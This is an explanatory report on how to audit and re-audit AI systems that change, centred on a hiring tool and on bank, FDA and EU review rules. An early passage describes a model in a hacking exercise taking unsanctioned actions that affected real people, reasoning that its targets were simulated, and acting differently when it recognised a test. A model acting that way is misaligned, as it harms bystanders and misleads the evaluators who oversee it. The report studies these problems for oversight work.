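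A test score can't simply stand in for a model's behaviour in use, and a reviewer needs to know how much the two differ and in which direction. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for providing little of this information. The company reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a particular choice the model made. It said little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

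A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as evidence even when the model wrote that nothing was real.

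Most bias audits avoid this problem. An audit of last year's hiring records, for example, examines decisions that the tool made about real applicants, when there was no test to recognise. An audit based on test data could still be affected, because the model might recognise the test. These experiments on agents didn't measure whether models treat applicants more evenly when they suspect a test.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as a way to measure known risks. The company combines them with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial auditing, in which testers look for failures. This combination is sensible because a fixed test can only check for problems that someone has already thought of.

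### Harms that build up over months

Some harms appear only over many replies. A reviewer could read one friendly, encouraging reply from a chatbot and find nothing wrong, but the same tone every night for three months might strengthen a lonely person's false belief that his neighbours are spying on him.

Several US states sued OpenAI over such concerns in 2026, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has added protections for teenagers and for users in distress.

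These are allegations, and only some of them describe harm that would require long use. A single reply can contain dangerous medical advice, which an ordinary test could catch, but encouraging a delusion is more likely to take weeks.

A trial before release would be unlikely to detect harm that develops slowly. Suppose a chatbot causes serious harm to one in 10,000 people who use it daily for three months. A two-week trial would end too early. A three-month trial with 500 people would have about a 5% chance of including a single case, and the company would still need a comparison group to tell whether the chatbot was the cause. Among 100 million such users, the same rate would mean 10,000 people harmed. The company could find them only by studying people already using the product.

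### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Several AI developers publish governance documents, called safety frameworks, about dangerous abilities that their models don't have yet. These frameworks are their answer to the criticism that governance documents look backwards. The developer sets a threshold for each ability and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to apply stronger safeguards before release, or not release the model.

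Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests that the company ran before release under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic hadn't settled whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, but it applied them as a precaution. These safeguards included protection against theft of the model's weights and narrow restrictions on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

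The policy is better suited to change than anything in New York's law, because a new ability triggers the safeguards whatever the date, even if nobody has yet been harmed.

Anthropic's lower threshold concerns chemical or biological weapons that already exist, and its higher one concerns novel ones. By September 2026 the company was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

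A test can reveal a dangerous capability before the company is ready to protect the model. Suppose a company's last three models scored 40, 48 and 56 on a biology test with a threshold of 80. Managers expect the next to score about 64 and plan to improve security over the following year. If it scores 85, the test has worked, but only after the model exists. Staff may already be using it, and its weights may be on servers with the old protection. A low score can also be misleading, because testers may have failed to get the model's best performance. Applying safeguards early, as Anthropic did in 2025, reduces this risk, but it also restricts some models that never needed them.

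Companies also choose which risks their thresholds cover, and they understandably concentrate on catastrophes. A model could therefore pass every biological weapons test and still submit a false tip to the police, which is a much less severe harm.

### Why the list has to get longer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider scope for audits of the leading AI companies, covering four risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. The audits would include systems that a company uses only internally, so they would have covered the work that produced the Philadelphia tip. Several authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and stand to benefit from more auditing.

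None of the four headings names discrimination, although it could fit under unintended behaviour. New York's law covers only discrimination by race and sex. An organisation that used just one of these lists would miss some risks, because agents can discriminate as well as cause the harms under the four headings. The employer's agent might score men and women equally, giving an impact ratio of 1 for the scores, but then offer women interview slots that are on average nine days later, when managers have already filled half the jobs.

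If a reviewer has 20 hours for each project, lengthening the list from eight questions to 20 cuts the time for each question from two and a half hours to one. Staff who already leave sections of a template blank will leave more blank. The employer can keep the list manageable by matching the questions to what the system can do. A tool that only produces a score needs no questions about outside websites. Once engineers give it a browser, it needs those questions as well as the bias audit.

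## Reviews designed for systems that change

Matching a review's questions to what a system can do works only if someone starts a new review when the engineers add the browser. Regulators have considered this problem, though critics of audits sometimes write as if none had. American bank supervisors have told banks since 2011 to keep checking their models after approval. The American medical-device regulator approves some software changes before the manufacturer makes them, and the European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment after a large enough change. These rules are the best evidence against the claim that reviews suit only stable systems. How much they help with the hiring tool depends on what triggers a new review and whether they cover language models.

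### Banks that keep checking

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter to banks. Two other bank regulators issued the same text.

Under the new guidance, as under the old, a bank has each model tested, normally before its first use, by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to get changes made. The bank then monitors whether the model still performs as expected while the bank's products, customers and markets change. As part of this monitoring, it compares predictions with outcomes. If a lending model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default and 4.5% do, the bank looks for the cause and may adjust or rebuild the model.

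Reasons for a bank to review a model again include results outside the bank's own limits and new uses, such as applying a model built for mortgages to car loans. Banks should also monitor the models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

An employer could copy most of this, but comparing predictions with events would be harder because the quality of someone's customer service is partly a manager's opinion, whereas a loan default is a recorded fact.

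The guidance has two limits. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face "supervisory criticism" just for ignoring it. A footnote also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to work out their own controls for them. So the regulators with the longest experience of monitoring models left out the ones that change fastest, and their guidance wouldn't cover a tool like the employer's, even at a bank. The exclusion doesn't show that monitoring fails on such models.

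In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that covers the excluded systems. The framework calls these systems "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order for what most people call AI. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. The bank may also adapt its checks to how fast a system changes and whether the provider updates it continuously.

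The OCC bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, not on how advanced the software is. A simple program that can send payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated one that drafts memos. The advice is sensible for the employer too, but the framework is not binding, even on banks.

### Approving a change before it happens

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead ask for approval of future changes in its original application by including a plan for them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what this plan should contain for devices that use AI. The manufacturer should describe each intended change and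 how it will retrain, test and release the new version, with pass marks fixed in advance. It should also assess the risks and benefits of the changes, both individually and together.

The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. The approved plan lets the manufacturer make the software faster, provided its accuracy doesn't fall below a stated level. The manufacturer retrains the software, finds that it runs 20% faster and is statistically as accurate as before, and releases it without a new application. The manufacturer then wants a version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug, but the plan doesn't mention doses, so it has to apply again.

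At least one company has updated a real device this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for clearing people without it. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for retraining. They also compared the two versions' results for subgroups of patients, to confirm that the update had not made the software worse for any of them.

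Few manufacturers use these plans, which are optional. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had one, and 15 of those were in radiology. Some of the other manufacturers may have planned no changes. Others may not have known what they would want to change, and a plan can cover only foreseen changes.

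*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on European rules, describes how manufacturers often sell software that never changes because an update can require a whole new assessment. The original assessment still matches the software, but patients go without improvements, and the software can become less accurate as hospitals and patients change.

Device manufacturers also have the advantage of deciding when their software changes. An employer that rents a model can only plan how it will respond to its provider's changes.

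### What counts as a substantial modification in Europe

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as substantial, an exception similar to the FDA's plans. The provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

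The employer is probably the tool's provider, so it would have these duties itself. If managers start using the scores for promotions, the purpose has changed and the employer needs a new assessment, unless the first one already covered promotions. It is less clear whether replacing the model in May also requires one. The replacement counts as substantial only if it affects compliance, and the employer can't know that without testing the new model. In practice, the employer has to run much of the assessment to find out whether the law requires one. For hiring tools, the provider also does the assessment itself, with no outside body to check it.

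The act covers the company that supplies the model in less detail. As Facchini reads it, the provider of a hiring system must monitor the system throughout its life, but the act sets no notice period for changes to a general-purpose model inside that system.

| Regime | What starts a new review | Who first decides that it has happened | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | Results outside set limits, or a new use | The bank | In use since 2011, revised in April 2026; excludes generative AI and agents |
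| OCC framework | A material change | The bank | Issued in November 2026; creates no duties for banks |
| FDA change control plans | A change outside the approved plan | The manufacturer | In use, but optional |
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification | The system's provider | Starts for hiring tools on 2 December 2027 |

All four regimes require a new review when the system changes, whereas New York requires one after a set period. But they also let the organisation that would have to pay for the review make the first decision about whether one is needed, much as New York lets employers decide whether its audit law applies.

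### Re-auditing the hiring tool

An event-triggered re-audit is a new audit started by a change to the system. Facchini recommends one whenever a provider announces that it will retire a model or redirects a model's name to a different model. The FDA's plans show how to set the pass mark beforehand. Companies have tried the parts separately, but nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole procedure at a real employer.

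The employer starts by requesting the model by a dated version name instead of a general one. Of the six companies whose documents Facchini examined, four offer general names that they redirect to newer models. The employer stores with every score the model name it requested, the name in the response, the instructions and the cut-off. It also stores the fingerprint, a code that some providers return to identify the set-up that produced the response.

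Next, the employer chooses a test set of 2,000 applications from people who stated their sex, half of them men and half women, and never changes it. The employer also keeps the exact instructions, which is how Facchini could rule out a changed prompt.

The employer then runs the audited version several times to see how much its results vary when nothing has changed. That variation can be large. In Facchini's study, one OpenAI model's preference for elite founders rose from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second halves of a single run, possibly by chance. An employer that measured only once could mistake such a change for the effect of a new model.

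The employer also writes down which events require which tests.

| Event | What the employer runs |
|---|---|
| The provider announces that it will retire the model | A full audit of the successor, before the switch |
| The provider redirects the name, or the fingerprint changes | The fixed test, on the same day |
| Engineers rewrite the instructions | The fixed test, before release |
| Managers move the cut-off | Only the arithmetic, using stored scores |
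| Managers find a new use | A new impact assessment, and a test on the people affected |

Suppose the audited model scores 500 of the 1,000 men and 450 of the 1,000 women in the fixed set above the cut-off of 70, so the impact ratio is 0.9. The provider then announces that it will retire the model, and the employer runs the same applications through the successor. The new model also scores 500 men above 70 but only 410 women, so the ratio falls to 0.82.

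Testing both models on the same applications makes it much easier to tell whether a drop from 45% to 41% in the share of women advanced is due to chance. Suppose the new model rejects 60 women whom the old model advanced and advances 20 whom it rejected. If the two models treated women alike apart from random variation, the 80 changed decisions would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. If the employer had tested each model on a different group of 1,000 women, a gap at least as large as the one between 45% and 41% would arise by chance about seven times in 100, and the employer could easily have dismissed the result.

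In the last step, the employer decides what to do with the tool, using rules it wrote in January. It might approve a new version with a ratio of at least 0.85, restrict one between 0.8 and 0.85, and withdraw anything lower. At 0.82 it restricts the tool, for example by having recruiters read every application that scores between 60 and 70. It can't give women a lower cut-off, because American law has banned that since 1991. The employer needs to set the limits early because by the time the result arrives, the old model will have a shutdown date and managers will have jobs to fill, so 0.82 will look good enough.

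Withdrawal also requires another way to screen applicants, which the employer needs anyway because a provider can take a model away. Facchini records that Anthropic's Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026.

If each application takes 2,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and a million tokens cost $5, the computing for a run through the fixed set costs $20. Staff time costs much more. If each re-audit takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, four changes a year would cost $8,000. An employer with thousands of applicants can afford that, but a dentist hiring one receptionist can't. A vendor could run the test once for all its customers, provided it reported the results at each customer's cut-off.

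A fixed set can't show that this summer's applicants include many parents returning to work, so the employer also needs a sample of recent applications. The set also measures only what the original audit measured, so it won't reveal that the tool has begun to follow instructions hidden in CVs. Facchini also advises testing both decisions and amounts, because a bias can move from one to the other. For a hiring tool, that means comparing the scores of those who passed as well as how many passed.

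### Changes that nobody announces

An event can trigger a re-audit only if the employer hears of it. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew within five weeks while its responses carried the same model name, so an employer watching for name changes and notices would have had no reason to re-audit. Facchini found that only Anthropic promises without restrictions that a pinned model will stay the same, but even that promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

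The employer can partly make up for this with a small automatic test. Every night, it could send 200 of its fixed applications to the model and count how many cross the cut-off in either direction. If that count varies at random around four on ordinary nights, an alarm set at 12 would go off by mistake about once in three years. The alarm would catch a replacement model that scores many people differently, but it could miss a change that affects only a few applicants from one group.

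The alarm prompts the employer to run the full test, but it doesn't give the employer control over the model. Facchini raises this objection to earlier proposals for constant auditing, which assume that whoever monitors a system can also change it. An employer that rents its model can't restore last month's version.

Only providers can close this gap. Facchini wants them to label every response with the version that produced it, and wants the law to require notice of changes. Some large customers may have negotiated such terms privately. The closest legal requirement is Colorado's duty to announce material updates, but it may not cover general-purpose models.

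### Checking all the time

Continuous auditing means software checks a system constantly, or at short intervals, while people use it. The idea is older than modern AI. Engineers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories built a continuous auditing system for the company's billing around 1990, when accountants realised they could no longer audit computer records once a year, as they had done with ledgers.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating the job as a statistical problem. The auditor sets a limit, such as an impact ratio of 0.8. As new decisions arrive, software updates its estimate of the risk that the system has crossed that limit, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. This is more a research agenda than a finished method, and it is hard to apply at an ordinary employer.

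Repeated tests produce false alarms. Suppose the employer checks one ratio every week with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If it checks all 23 ratios in a full New York audit this way, it should expect about 60 false alarms a year, and staff will soon stop reading them.

A stricter test reduces the number of false alarms. If the employer allows a false alarm only once in 1,000 tests, the chance of one in a year of weekly checks on a single ratio falls to 5%, but the test will miss more real changes. The employer could also confirm each alarm with a second test on different applications. With a 5% false-alarm rate in both tests, the yearly chance of a confirmed false alarm would be about 12%. Statistical methods designed for repeated testing keep the total risk of a false alarm fixed however often the employer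 checks.

For most employers, the larger problem is too little data. Suppose the employer receives 100 applications a week, about 50 of them from women. To have an 80% chance of noticing that women's selection rate has fallen from 45% to 41%, it would need about 2,400 women's applications from before the change and as many from after it. At 50 a week, collecting the second group would take 48 weeks. The fixed test found the same drop in one run. This employer would mostly be watching random variation, so constant monitoring of live decisions suits it much less than it suits a vendor with a million applicants.

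The wait is longer if applicants don't state their sex or race, since the auditor can't count them. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the true outcomes needed to judge a system may also come late or never. An employer may need a year to learn whether a new employee is any good, and by then the model that selected her may no longer be in use. A fixed set partly avoids these problems because the employer can choose people whose sex it knows, although they may differ from those who left the question blank.

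More data can't settle what to measure either. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict reoffending, was unfair because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for defendants of any race. Vadlamani and colleagues show an auditing tool that confirms both claims. Continuous monitoring could have kept confirming both, but a judge would still have had to decide which kind of fairness mattered.

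### Auditors that are also software

Auditors can calculate a ratio with arithmetic alone, but someone has to read an agent's emails to tell whether they are harmful. No employer can pay people to read all of them, so auditors increasingly use language models. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested this by having 71 auditors look for failures in shopping chatbots with and without AI help, in either order. One AI agent suggested what to try, a second flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report.

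With this help, the share of attempts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of approaches. But the auditors often accepted the agents' judgements and reports with few changes. Human oversight of an automated audit may therefore be little more than a formality unless somebody checks how often the human disagrees with the agents.

The study covers one kind of chatbot, and several of its authors work at eBay, which has an obvious use for the method. Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to repeat a successful attack after a fix. They saw the auditing agents as more systems to test and maintain.

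A change in the auditing model can look like a change in the tool it audits. Suppose the hiring agent sends 100 harmful emails a month, and the auditing model catches 80 of them. If the provider improves the auditing model so that it catches 90, the number of reported failures rises by an eighth, although the hiring agent behaves as before. The employer can guard against this by keeping a few hundred emails that people have already judged and running every new auditing model on them. It should also avoid changing the hiring agent's model and the auditing model in the same week.

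### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that each finding in an audit of a leading AI company should come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and should lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

They also want the timing of reviews to depend on how quickly things change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance and safety culture, in depth at set intervals. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor anything that can change overnight, such as a model's settings and its answers to customers.

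For the hiring tool, a finding might read: "The impact ratio for women is 0.9, as long as the tool uses this version of the model, the instructions of 12 January and a cut-off of 70." When the engineers rewrite the instructions in July, the finding expires, and the employer has to remove it from its careers page or test the tool again.

No hiring audit seems to work this way yet, and the idea would face practical difficulties. An auditor can't withdraw a finding unless she knows the instructions have changed, so she needs either access to the employer's settings or an honest report from the employer. The employer would also prefer vague conditions, because a finding that holds "while the tool remains substantially similar" would hardly ever lapse.

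Strict conditions could also do harm. If every change cancels the audit, engineers may put off repairing a security flaw, much as device manufacturers freeze their software. A sensible finding would remain valid for perhaps two weeks after an urgent repair, while the employer repeats the test. Readers would also have to understand that a lapsed finding means only that nobody has tested the current version, not that anything is wrong with the tool.

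Brundage and colleagues add a scale with four levels of assurance, so that readers can see how far an audit relied on what the company told the auditor. The first level matches the best current practice. They recommend the second, which gives auditors more access to confidential information, as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

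### Who keeps the standards current

Repeating an audit with the same questions can miss risks that have emerged since the last one. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed audit standards for AI are actively harmful because they multiply, contradict each other and soon go out of date. They propose a permanent board that keeps revising the standards, as boards already do for accounting.

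Their best example is AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that ran a language model repeatedly so that it could carry out a multi-step plan. Audits of those models had not tested for this ability because people assumed that models which only produced text couldn't have it. The models themselves hadn't changed. Manheim and colleagues make a similar point about biology, where a model that poses no danger today could become dangerous when somebody releases a better tool for designing organisms. An employer that re-audits only when its own system changes would miss both cases.

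A standards board could respond by adding a new test for every model already in use. This would shorten the delay but not remove it, because the board would usually act after somebody had found the problem. The board might be slow, as it was with Europe's delayed technical standards. Manheim and colleagues also warn that companies can come to dominate the bodies that write their standards.

Frequent revision would also make results harder to compare than New York's, which all come from one formula. When an accounting board changes a rule, companies can often recalculate earlier years from their old records. An AI auditor may be unable to redo earlier audits if the provider has retired the old model. A board could reduce this problem by having auditors use both the old and new methods for a year.

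Brundage and colleagues propose a related body, an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body the United States set up to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation for bad work, and the government would approve its standards. Both bodies are still proposals. New York's experience suggests that the auditor of auditors is more urgent, because the city agency missed most of the potential violations that the State Comptroller's staff found in the same audits.

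### Assessors inside the companies

AI companies have begun to try one part of these proposals, giving outsiders deep and lasting access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

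OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements suit changing systems because an assessor who is already inside the company can examine a new model without first negotiating a contract, and can also examine models that the company uses only internally. They also give assessors more access than Axon's ethics board had, which learned about products mainly from Axon's own presentations and answers.

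The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' independence and power, however. Examiners work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies agreed to have them, and they have no legal power to stop a release. The companies can also redact the assessors' reports. They have good reason to remove details that would help somebody steal a model or build a weapon, but readers can't tell whether a passage was removed for security or to avoid embarrassment. The assessors could help by stating how many passages the company removed and whether they agreed with each removal.

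A delay in publishing a report on a model could be harmless or could defeat the report's purpose, depending on how long the model stays in use. If the report comes out three months after the model's release and the company replaces the model after four, customers have one month to use the report.

Both arrangements are too new to judge by their results. Three of OpenAI's four assessors had staff who co-wrote the January proposal, so the people testing the idea include some who argued for it. The assessors' work also concerns the AI companies' own models and practices, so the employer would still have to find out for itself how a new model scores its applicants.
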